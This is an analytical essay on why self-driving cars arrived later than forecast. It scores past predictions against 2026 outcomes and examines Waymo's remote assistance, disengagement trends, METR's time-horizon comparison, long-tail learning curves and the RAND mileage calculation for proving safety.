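The table below applies explicit tests to forecasts from the previous section. For now, the tests allow remote assistance. Where a forecast was vaguely worded, the test is based on one reasonable reading of it.

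| Forecast | Deadline | Test | Result by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: driverless technology on the market | 2020 | Anyone can take a driverless ride in one city | Yes, October 2020 | None |
| Foxx: people can get into an autonomous car | 2021 | Same | Yes, October 2020 | None |
| Urmson: small deployments | 2024 | Same | Yes, October 2020 | None |
| Christiano's bet: ten cities | July 2023 | Anyone can ride in ten cities | Yes, August or October 2026 | About 3 years |
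| Foxx: families across the country can call a car | 2021 | Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No, 14 cities | About 5 years so far |
| Aurora's partners: tens of thousands of vehicles | 2020 or 2021 | At least 20,000 robotaxis in the US | No, 4,488 at Waymo | About 5 years so far |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | A million in driverless operation | No | Almost 6 years so far |
| Musk: complete autonomy | December 2017 | Owners can use their own cars in driverless operation | No, as of January 2026 | At least 8 years |

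The forecasts that did well were only about permitted use in some unspecified place, so one service in one metropolitan area could satisfy them. Forecasts of large numbers of cars, or of cars that could go anywhere, did badly. Musk forecast a million robotaxis, which is more than 200 times the size of Waymo's fleet six years after his deadline. Google's target also failed if it meant a car that people could buy.

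Market analysts' numerical forecasts were no better. Juniper Research's forecast for 2025 was over 4,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet in late 2026, and even the much lower market forecast for 2024 was about 30 times the size of that fleet. Both forecasts covered more than one American company, but adding the fleets of Baidu and its Chinese rivals would not account for differences that large.

### Does remote assistance disqualify a service?

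Brooks argues that companies promised cars that would drive themselves and delivered something less. He says Waymo has three separate crews. Customer agents talk to passengers. Other staff send the cars commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out to the cars to deal with physical problems, and earn around $20 for a simple job such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

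Brooks saw an example on his own street. A delivery truck had parked outside his house with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze by. Brooks stood in its way three times. The car then waited, turned partway around, stopped for a few seconds and drove off uphill. Brooks inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have understood the situation at once.

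In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies do not advertise how often their cars need remote help, but that people believed it to be every few miles. In California's data, Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which is about one every 200 miles, or one for every 25 rides. The count may leave out help that a car gets without stopping, so it does not prove Brooks wrong, but it suggests that the cars handle far more of the driving on their own than he supposed. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

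The objection to Brooks is that he has changed his standard for self-driving. Waymo passes the test he proposed in 2019. He says "self driving" originally meant having no remote driver who offers control inputs, but Waymo's remote staff do not steer or brake. The forecasts in the table did not mention remote staff.

Brooks forecast that a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not arrive before 2032. He has since acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like that, eight years early. He does not count the forecast as a miss, because humans are in the loop and because Waymo's cars are more selective than human drivers about where they stop. He added a scoring category for such cases, called "hemming and hawing". In mid-2026, however, he agreed to count services with remote operators when he scored his forecast about fifty cities, which holds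 either way. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, his only remaining reason not to count it as a miss would be the limits on where the cars stop.

Someone who forecast in 2016 that the public would soon ride in cars with no driver was describing something that now exists. Brooks is right, though, that a car that sometimes needs a person is a different product from one that never does, with different costs. Under his strict rule, even the first three forecasts in the table failed, and the delay for "any public service" is about six years so far, instead of zero. The forecasts about a million robotaxis or privately owned cars failed with or without that rule.

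### Fifty cities, and the share of all trips

Brooks forecast that self-driving car services would not reach fifty big cities before 2028, and in mid-2026, 18 months early, he declared the forecast correct. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten during 2026 and could not see how it would then reach fifty in 2027.

Waymo has grown faster than that, reaching 14 cities by September 2026, but Brooks's conclusion still looks safe. Waymo added nine cities in the first nine months of 2026, and at that pace it would have about 30 by the end of 2027. If its number of cities instead grew 2.8-fold again, as it did between the end of 2025 and September 2026, it would have about 39. Waymo lists Chicago, New York, Boston and many others among the cities it serves or plans to serve, but the first public ride in a city can come long after Waymo announces its plan. It announced its plan for Miami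 in December 2024 and opened there to everyone 16 months later.

Robotaxis are still a tiny part of American transport. By Brooks's figures, there are about 260 million cars in the country, and Waymo has one robotaxi for every 58,000 of them. Its share of trips is larger because each robotaxi carries passengers all day. If the average car made two trips a day, Americans would take about 3.6 billion car trips a week, and Waymo's half a million would be roughly one in 7,000. Waymo would have to grow about 700-fold to provide one trip in ten. That would take nine years if it kept tripling every 18 months, and few companies grow that fast for so long.

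The journalist Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Timothy Lee, who had written extensively about the technology, doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. National Review reported that the two made a bet on it. Driverless rides are still unavailable in most of the United States, so Lee's view has held up much better.

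The longest delay is for cars that people own. Brooks recalls that in the 2010s a "self-driving car" meant a family car that took its owner wherever they asked, while the term now means a taxi. In 2024 Musk announced that Tesla's taxi service would use specially built vehicles instead of customers' cars, and Brooks now thinks personal cars are unlikely to double as driverless taxis before 2050. In December 2026, Musk told shareholders that the computer Tesla had presented at its 2019 investor event has a hardware fault that leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth. AIAIAI.FYI reported that about 4 million cars contain this computer.

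Some well-informed people still expect self-driving cars that can drive anywhere soon. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the blogger codinghorror announced a $10,000 bet with the programmer John Carmack, who says level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Waymo's cars would not qualify, however many cities they served, because level 5 allows no limits on roads or weather.

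## How fast did the driving systems improve, and what did the trend predict?

Waymo's test cars in California drove almost nine times as far between disengagements in 2018 as in 2015. Someone who extended that trend at the end of 2018 would have predicted driverless cars between about 2022 and 2040, depending on the assumed pace and on how safe the cars had to be. Most of the executives had predicted earlier dates. But disengagements are a poor measure of safety, and the trend did not last.

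### Waymo's record in California

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements every year. Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the American public's only standardised measure of the technology. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* gives a rate of 0.8 safety-related disengagements per thousand miles for 2015 and 0.2 for 2016. Waymo reported a rate of 0.09 for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. The later figures below come from VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* for 2019, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* for 2023 and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* for 2025.

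| Year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 424,000 | 341 | About 1,250 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | About 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | About 110 | 13,219 |
| 2023 | About 3.7 million | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 |

Between 2015 and 2018 the distance doubled about every 11.5 months, but that average depends heavily on 2016, when the distance quadrupled. It rose by 9% in 2017 and almost doubled in 2018. Without 2016, the doubling time is about 22 months. In the seven years from 2018 to 2025, the distance grew by only 75%.

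Waymo was also the leader, so its record gives a more optimistic forecast than most other companies' records would. In 2018, Uber's cars drove 0.4 miles per disengagement, or about 2,500 disengagements per thousand miles. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo and Cruise both averaged around 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles, Pony.ai 0.2 and Zoox 0.6, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

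### What a disengagement measures

California counts only disengagements that followed a failure of the technology or were needed for safety, and the companies decide which events qualify. Critics complain that this gives companies room to withhold some failures, VentureBeat reports.

Many of the events they do report would have been harmless, as Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Waymo then simulates what the car would have done, and the results range from no problem to a serious crash. The software also gives up control when one of its internal checks fails, even though ordinary software recovers from most such faults. Hardware caused 13 of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, according to The Robot Report, so about a fifth of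 that year's total had little to do with how well the software drove.

Companies can also change what they count. Apple reported every type of disengagement in the first half of 2018, including routine software warnings, but only significant ones in the second half, according to the version of *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* on Templeton's blog. Cruise went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second, which it attributed to both upgrades and new testing procedures. Baidu's reported figure rose 88-fold, from 205 miles in 2018 to about 18,000 in 2019, and passed Waymo's, but the 2019 figure is based on only four cars and six disengagements.

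The choice of roads matters at least as much. Urmson asked whether the rate over 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads is comparable to the rate over 100 miles in a busy city such as Pittsburgh. Waymo says it seeks out difficult places and expects more disengagements when it enters new territory or teaches the cars new skills. Its disengagement rate could therefore stay flat while its software improved, and another company's rate could fall because the company had moved to easier streets.

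Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that better software may make safety drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so that they fail to intervene when they should. This would lower the disengagement rate without making the car safer. The researchers also warn that using the rate to measure safety would encourage companies to lower the rate instead of improving safety.

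California eventually agreed with the critics and removed the reporting requirement in new rules drawn up in 2025 and 2026, because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) proposes replacement measures that include hard braking, driverless cars that get stuck, and malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably.

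### Turning the trend into a date

For all its faults, the measure allows a simple forecast. Edwin Olson, who headed the driverless-shuttle company May Mobility, made one in a 2019 essay, *The Moore's Law for Self-Driving Vehicles*, using a doubling time of about 16 months. The method needs a starting distance, a target distance and a doubling time. If m is the target in miles, the number of doublings still needed after 2018 is

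n = log₂(m / 11,017)

and multiplying n by the doubling time gives the wait.

The most demanding target is the death rate of human drivers. Zhao and colleagues use the American figure for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. This is about 8,300 times Waymo's distance in 2018, so the cars needed 13 more doublings. These would take until 2031 at 11.5 months each, until 2036 at 16 months, and until 2040 at 20 months, the pace that METR later estimated for Tesla's driver assistance.

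Templeton's rough figures for human drivers provide several easier targets:

| Event for human drivers | Miles per event | Doublings needed | Date at 11.5 months | Date at 16 months | Date at 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor knock | 100,000 | 3.2 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Crash reported to an insurer | 250,000 | 4.5 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Crash reported to the police | 500,000 | 5.5 | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
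| Crash with an injury | 1.5 million | 7.1 | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Death | 92 million | 13.0 | 2031 | 2036 | 2040 |

Small errors in the human figures barely change the predicted dates, because the scale is logarithmic. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives a death rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles for 2024, and using it instead of the 2013 rate makes the predicted date less than three months earlier. The choice of event matters far more, because the human rates for minor collisions and deaths are almost ten doublings apart, which is about nine years at the fastest pace in the table and 16 at the slowest.

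The calculation's main flaw is that it compares how often a safety driver takes over from the software with how often a human driver hits something or kills someone, though a disengagement would not necessarily have led to a crash. If only one disengagement in 100 would have, Waymo's cars would have crashed about once every 1.1 million miles in 2018 without intervention, which is already better than the human figure for police-reported crashes. The true ratio also depends on the severity of the crash. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises against combining disengagements with collisions without an explicit model of severity, which a forecaster outside Waymo could not easily build. Templeton believed that Waymo's cars went much further than 11,000 miles between necessary interventions, but Waymo had not published that number for a long time.

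Even predicting the next disengagement was difficult. Zhao and colleagues fitted models that engineers use to track faults in ordinary software to 51 months of Waymo's data, then used them to predict the distance from each disengagement to the next. Their predictions differed, and most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the team corrected the models for their past errors, the best estimate of the median distance was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. That fits Waymo's own average of one disengagement every 11,017 miles, which implies a median of about 7,600 miles if the rate is constant.

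Zhao and colleagues considered such models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. Each software update could break the trend, or even make failures much more frequent, and the model would not reflect the change until the next failure.

### The same forecast two years earlier

Most of the promises in the table of public forecasts date from 2015 to 2017, when the trend looked very different. In early 2017, Waymo's record contained two annual figures, and the distance had quadrupled from the first to the second, a doubling time of just under six months. Extending that trend to one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles gives spring 2020, close to the date many executives were naming. Extending it to the human death rate gives late 2023.

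A year later, with the 2017 figure added, the average doubling time was about 11 months, and the same two calculations gave dates of about the start of 2024 and late 2030. The one extra data point had delayed the first date by almost four years and the second by about seven. Extrapolating only from the latest year's 9% improvement would have given a doubling time of about eight years.

A careful forecaster in 2017 would have given a very wide range, because two data points are not enough to tell whether growth is exponential. Even so, the result weakens the claim that extrapolating the trend would have prevented the optimistic forecasts. Extrapolation would have helped prevent them in 2019, but in early 2017 it would have supported them for a fairly easy target.

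### What happened after 2018

The disengagement trend stopped holding almost immediately. Waymo reported 19,234 miles between disengagements in 2025. If that distance had kept doubling every 11.5 months, it would have reached about 1.7 million miles by then. Doubling every 16 months would have brought it to about 420,000 miles, and doubling every 20 months to about 200,000.

A change in what the reports cover probably explains much of the shortfall. California does not require disengagement reports for driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly, compared with 3.35 million test miles in the 2025 reporting year. Once a car could handle a neighbourhood without a safety driver, its miles there could drop out of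 the statistics. The remaining tests presumably involved newer vehicles, unfamiliar areas and harder conditions. The rankings also became odd, with Zoox reporting 60,682 miles per disengagement in 2025, three times Waymo's distance, although it ran a much smaller passenger service.

Crash records suggest much faster progress. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined the 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by October 2023. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is equivalent to one such crash every 2.4 million miles, better than Templeton's looser national figure of one every 1.5 million. The fastest forecast in the table had the cars reaching that level in 2025. However, Waymo's rate is based on about three crashes,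 and it provides very little information about deaths.

Waymo opened its service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, before it had reached any of the targets in the table. Its latest annual figure for California was then 13,219 miles per disengagement, about one seven-thousandth of the distance human drivers travel per death. The company evidently relied on other evidence. The disengagement forecast was therefore too pessimistic about when a first service in a small area would open, even at its fastest pace and with its easiest target.

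### METR's comparison with other fields

In July 2025, METR asked whether the exponential growth it had found in software tasks also occurred elsewhere. It used published scores on nine existing benchmarks to estimate a 50% time horizon for each leading model. Driving had no suitable benchmark, so METR used a separate method based on Tesla's driver-assistance software.

The Tesla data come from a website that combines surveys of owners with two tracking apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements for each version of the software, discarded versions with little mileage, and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted miles into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour of driving without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon h is

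h = T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69T

where T is the average time between disengagements. A car that averages ten hours between disengagements has a horizon of about seven hours.

On this measure, Tesla's software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming doubled two to six times a year. AI systems that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but their horizons grew at a similar rate. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

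Tesla owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well, which would lengthen the estimated horizon. METR thinks a larger problem is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla and does not publish the data needed for an estimate. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's driver assistance and may not apply to driverless operation.

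Driving was also the only field in the study with results from real use. The other scores came from benchmarks, whose tasks are easy to run and grade, so developers can more easily train models to do well on them. Researchers may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress. Driving systems may have improved slowly because driving is unusually hard, or because progress in real use is generally slower than progress on benchmarks. One real-world case is not enough to distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for other kinds of automation.

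The same horizon length means different things in different fields. Applying METR's formula to Waymo's 2018 figure, at 30 miles per hour, gives a horizon of about 255 hours, about 150 times the 100-minute software horizon in METR's 2025 study. Yet Waymo was still almost two years from opening a driverless service to the public in one metropolitan area. This fits Christiano's point that driving depends on vigilance, while programmers can test their code before anyone relies on it.

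METR's current page on time horizons still refers readers to the 2025 study for fields other than software, and METR does not appear to have published a newer estimate for driving. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth in software time horizons in METR's 2026 update at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly 1.5-fold a year for Tesla's driver assistance in the 2025 study.

### Do the failed promises count against trend extrapolation?

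The executives' failed dates are weak evidence against extending measured trends, because the executives did not extend any. By early 2019, a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected the cars to match humans on police-reported crashes in 2024 at the earliest, and on deaths in 2031 at the earliest. Those dates imply a long wait for wide use. Ten American cities had an open service in 2026, which fits that forecast much better than it fits Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020. On this view, forecasters should have paid more attention to trends.

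Critics were already using disengagements as a measure at the time, so the usual reply that the right measure and target became obvious only later is only partly true of the measure. Every year from 2017, the blogger Filip Piekniewski plotted disengagements against human crashes and deaths. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) admitted that the comparison was poor, and used it because there was no other. The writer Marchand argued from Waymo's 2017 report that the cars were less safe than human drivers and improving more slowly than their promoters suggested. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* objected that Marchand had read far too much into limited data. The objection was fair, since Waymo's distance per disengagement almost doubled the following year, although the promoters' dates were much too early.

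The reply is more convincing about the safety target, because the disengagement data don't show whether a car must match humans on minor collisions, injuries or deaths before a company removes the safety driver. The choice of target moves the forecast by nine to 16 years. Outside forecasters also had to guess how many disengagements would have ended in a crash. Waymo's engineers could estimate this from their simulations, so they could turn the trend into a date much better than outsiders could. But they would still have had to predict how much evidence of safety the company and its regulators would demand.

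## Why do rare situations take so long to master?

The usual engineering explanation for the delay is the long tail of rare situations. Once developers have fixed the common problems, a test car must drive much further to find each new one, and fixing it may not help with the others. This explains why progress slows, but some of Waymo's failures in 2026 happened in common situations.

### What confuses a driverless car

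Some situations are inherently strange. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has seen runway crossings on naval air stations where stop signs tell drivers to give way to fighter jets. Others are ordinary but missing from the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman also describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on data without rain or construction zones.

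Other situations combine familiar things in ways that change what the car should do. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and later drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car also has to work out whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Such combinations multiply quickly, since twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion. The blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues on similar grounds that patching one rare problem won't fix the rest.

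A situation that cars can manage can also cause trouble when it happens in many places at once. According to a company statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Having the cars ask remote staff for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts, but it did not work in this one.

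Self-driving cars have also had trouble with school buses, which are common. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for them. Koopman therefore counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. By this definition, any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case, so no failure could count against the long-tail account. To be testable, the account has to define rare situations by how often they occur on the road.

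### Two cars with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman compared two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and completes a billion miles of testing.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, and each comes up once every 100 million miles. During the test it meets each kind about ten times, so with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, and each comes up once every 100 billion miles. It also has about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all of them are different, so the engineers learn about only 1% of the kinds. After they fix those, the car travels 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

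Koopman's numbers are illustrative. Nobody could tell the two cars apart by their initial failure rates. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that if real surprises resemble the second car's, developers who only drive their cars and fix each failure may never reach acceptable safety. A car would also need to recognize unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

Companies now rely on remote assistance for rare situations. Koopman thinks this works only if the car can detect when it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote worker must then understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct. Koopman expects it to take at least a decade before cars can handle enough rare situations by themselves, if they ever can.

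### How quickly do surprises become rarer?

Koopman's imaginary surprises are all equally rare, while real situations range from daily events to once-in-a-lifetime ones. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out how fast errors fall in the general case, for a learner that only memorises what it has met. To apply this to driving, suppose that every mile brings one situation and that type k has probability p_k. After n miles, the car has still not met type k with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The chance that the next mile brings an unseen type is therefore

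U(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

where the sum runs over all types.

Now rank the types from most to least common and let p_k be proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. If a is 2, the tenth type is 100 times rarer than the first. After n miles, the car has probably met the types that come up more than once every n miles, which are roughly the first n^(1/a) on the list. The combined probability of all the later types is proportional to (n^(1/a))^(1−a), so

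U(n) ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail and the more driving each improvement takes:

| a | Total miles for 10 times fewer surprises | Total miles for 100 times fewer surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Hubbard's figures on remote assistance imply that Waymo drove about 33 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At that pace, driving 100 times as far would take 25 years, and 100,000 times as far would take 25,000 years.

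*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same formula and notes that researchers had already found it in debugging, assembly and repair work. But the formula relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the car learns nothing about a type of situation until it first encounters it, then masters it immediately and never forgets it. It also assumes that each mile is an independent draw from an infinite list of types whose probabilities never change. Finally, it counts all surprises equally, whether they delay a passenger or kill a pedestrian.

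Several of these assumptions are false for driving. The power cut caused thousands of related situations in one day. Waymo's software change in 2026 did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The probabilities also change over time. For example, people could put traffic cones on robotaxis only once robotaxis were in use.

The list may also be finite, in which case surprises eventually disappear much faster than the formula predicts. Hutter saw this with the words of a real book, where the error at first followed a power law and later fell below it. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason for scaling laws. The formula explains how progress could become very slow, but it can't predict when a car will be ready, because the required mileage depends heavily on a, and neither Hutter nor Novikov estimates its value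 for driving.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described developing a self-driving system as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He recalled that his team at Tesla then gained two or three nines over about five years.

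Two nines in five years would mean that reliability doubled about every nine months, and three would mean that it doubled every six months. METR estimates that the reliability of Tesla's software doubles every 20 months, which adds one nine in five and a half years. The two estimates may cover different periods and kinds of failure, and Karpathy was unsure of the number of nines.

Karpathy's rule is far more optimistic than the long-tail formula. If each nine takes the same work, five nines take five times as much work as one. In the formula with a = 2, each nine multiplies the miles by 100, so five nines multiply them by 10 billion. But Karpathy meant all work, including better sensors, software and methods as well as more driving.

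Over a limited period, the two accounts can also produce the same dates. If Waymo's total mileage kept tripling every 18 months, as its fleet recently has, each additional nine would take a little over six years with a = 2 and almost 16 years with a = 1.25. The nines would arrive at regular intervals, as in Karpathy's account, but only while the fleet kept growing at that rate.

A company could tell the accounts apart by plotting its failure rate against total miles instead of dates. If each nine required a similar number of extra miles, the plot would support Karpathy's rule, with miles as the measure of work. If each nine multiplied the total miles by a similar factor, the plot would fit the formula. That fit would not prove that rare situations were the cause, because Novikov shows that other mechanisms, such as a mixture of learners that improve at different speeds, produce curves of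 the same shape.

A more direct measure would be the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once. Dividing that number by the total miles driven estimates the chance that the next mile brings a new type. After a billion miles, Koopman's first car would have almost no types that had occurred only once. The second would have about 1,000, which correctly implies about one new type every million miles. Engineers would still have to decide when two failures belong to the same type.

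Self-driving cars could take a long time to arrive even without a heavy tail of rare situations. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests that some products have little economic value until their reliability passes a high threshold. A car that gained a nine of reliability every two years (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) would then seem stuck for a long time, even though its progress never slowed.

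### Why average error can fall without fewer rare failures

Rare situations barely affect a model's average error. Suppose that 0.1% of miles are unusual and that the model's error on them is five times its error on routine miles. Halving the error on routine miles alone lowers the average by almost 50%, while halving the error on unusual miles alone lowers it by only 0.25%. A developer who trains a model to reduce average error is therefore mostly training it on routine driving.

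The average also hides sudden changes. In Hutter's model, the learner goes from failing on a type to mastering it in a single step. When it masters thousands of types at different times, the average falls smoothly, and a forecaster who sees only the curve can't tell which types the learner still fails on.

Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the data in their scaling study at Waymo. At Koopman's illustrative rate, the study's 5.6 million miles would contain five or six unsafe surprises. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trained on more data. The team suspects this is partly because a model needs many examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

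The researchers chose interesting and varied scenes for their simulated driving test, so the fall in failures shows that larger models drove better in more than routine traffic. But they reported only a combined total of collisions and departures from human pace, which could fall without any drop in collisions. Other software had already located the vehicles and pedestrians, so the study hardly tested whether a car would recognise a person in a yellow raincoat. The researchers also warned that the range of compute they tested was too narrow to establish a power law for these failures.

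### Can developers shorten the tail?

The long-tail formula's most pessimistic assumption is that a car learns nothing about a situation before meeting it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case isn't always difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car that has learned to avoid a sofa in the road will probably avoid a wardrobe too. This generalisation reduces the number of separate things to learn, but it doesn't necessarily change the shape of the tail. If a system sorts situations into groups fixed in advance, Hutter's formula still applies, with groups in place of types. The exponent can change if the system finds better groupings as it gets more data, which Hutter considers more plausible.

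Waymo's expansion in 2026 is good evidence of generalisation, since the company could hardly have managed it if its cars had to learn each city from scratch. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a model can learn to drive partly by watching other road users, and that ten miles of observed driving are as useful as two to three miles of a person driving the test car. But the rate of stops for remote assistance in California did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, although harder routes may have hidden an improvement.

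Developers can also collect rare cases deliberately. Novikov calculated the effect for four types of situation that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real cases. With only five training examples, matching those frequencies works better than sampling all four types equally. With 20, equal sampling leaves 0.3% of real cases unlearned, compared with 2.4% for matching.

In the long-tail formula, perfect targeting reduces the growth in data needed for each nine, or tenfold cut in surprises, by a factor of ten. If a developer could collect one example of every type of situation in order of frequency, each nine would take ten times as many examples with a = 2, instead of 100 times as many miles. With a = 1.25, it would still take 10,000 times as many examples, and somebody would have to find or create them.

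Experiments suggest that targeting rare situations helps. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues trained driving models on 30,000 hours of data and improved them significantly by adding more long-tail scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a Waymo dataset of rare situations, meant to address the complaint that the usual public datasets contain mostly normal driving. Its 4,021 segments last about 12 hours in total, according to the paper's abstract. They can help researchers compare systems, but they are far too few to measure the failure rate of a good one. The school bus case shows that extra examples don't always work. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one network goes from camera images to driving decisions, makes a bad habit harder to correct.

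Simulation can supply situations that a fleet would not encounter for decades. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a generator that produces simulated camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Its examples include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded street with floating furniture. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that the generator let the company explore situations its fleet had never observed.

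Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. A generator weakens this objection because it can add details that no engineer specified, but someone still has to choose what to generate and judge whether the result is realistic. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that developers who re-run the same simulations until the car passes remove only the faults those simulations can expose. Waymo's cars have had trouble with closed freeway lanes, which fits this concern because road closures are much easier to think of than tornadoes.

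Large pretrained models might reduce the need for examples, because they learn about the world from text and images before anyone trains them to drive. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel argued that pretraining now provides much of this common sense, so taking a current system into a new field should resemble taking a robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought these models still had many gaps. Waymo's growth in 2026 supports Patel's point about new cities.

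Waymo uses such a model alongside a faster system that handles immediate reactions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trained the slower model with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), show a model of this type working out whether a car may park in a certain spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. A network trained only on recorded driving would struggle with that question.

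These demonstrations don't compare failure rates with and without the pretrained model. Waymo (2026) was still describing the two-part design in August, three months before its cars drove into the closure on US 101. The cars might have made more such mistakes without the model, so the incident doesn't show that the model is useless. But Waymo already knew about this kind of mistake and had tried to fix it, so a lack of common sense about unfamiliar scenes can't fully explain what happened.

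## Why does it take so long to show that a driverless car is safe?

A driverless car can be safer than human drivers for years before anyone can show it. People drive a very long way between serious crashes, so a test fleet must drive even further before its crash record is useful evidence. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had 11 crashes. Researchers compared the cars with human drivers and found signs of fewer minor crashes, but the cars had driven too few miles to support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

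### The RAND calculation

How many miles would be enough? In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked this out for the research institute RAND. They started from the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same rate r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Once that chance falls to 5%, a record with no deaths gives 95% confidence that the car's true rate is below the human one. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

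n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

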